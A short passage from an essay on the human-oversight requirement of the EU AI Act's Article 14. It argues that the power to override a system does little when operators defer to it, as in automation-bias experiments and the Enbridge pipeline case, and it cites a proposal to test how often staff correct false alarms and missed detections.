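Article 14 requires more than awareness, because people must also be able to override the system and stop it. This protects against a machine that would otherwise act on its own, but people may not use that power. The participants in these experiments were already free to reject the advice, and many didn't. Enbridge's operators could stop the pumps and had a rule for when to do so, but they kept pumping. An override also doesn't help when a detector misses a target, since there is no alarm to reverse.

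Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. A regulator could ask for a test in which staff work through realistic cases, including some where the system raises a false alarm and others where it misses a target. The test would measure how often staff correct each kind of mistake.
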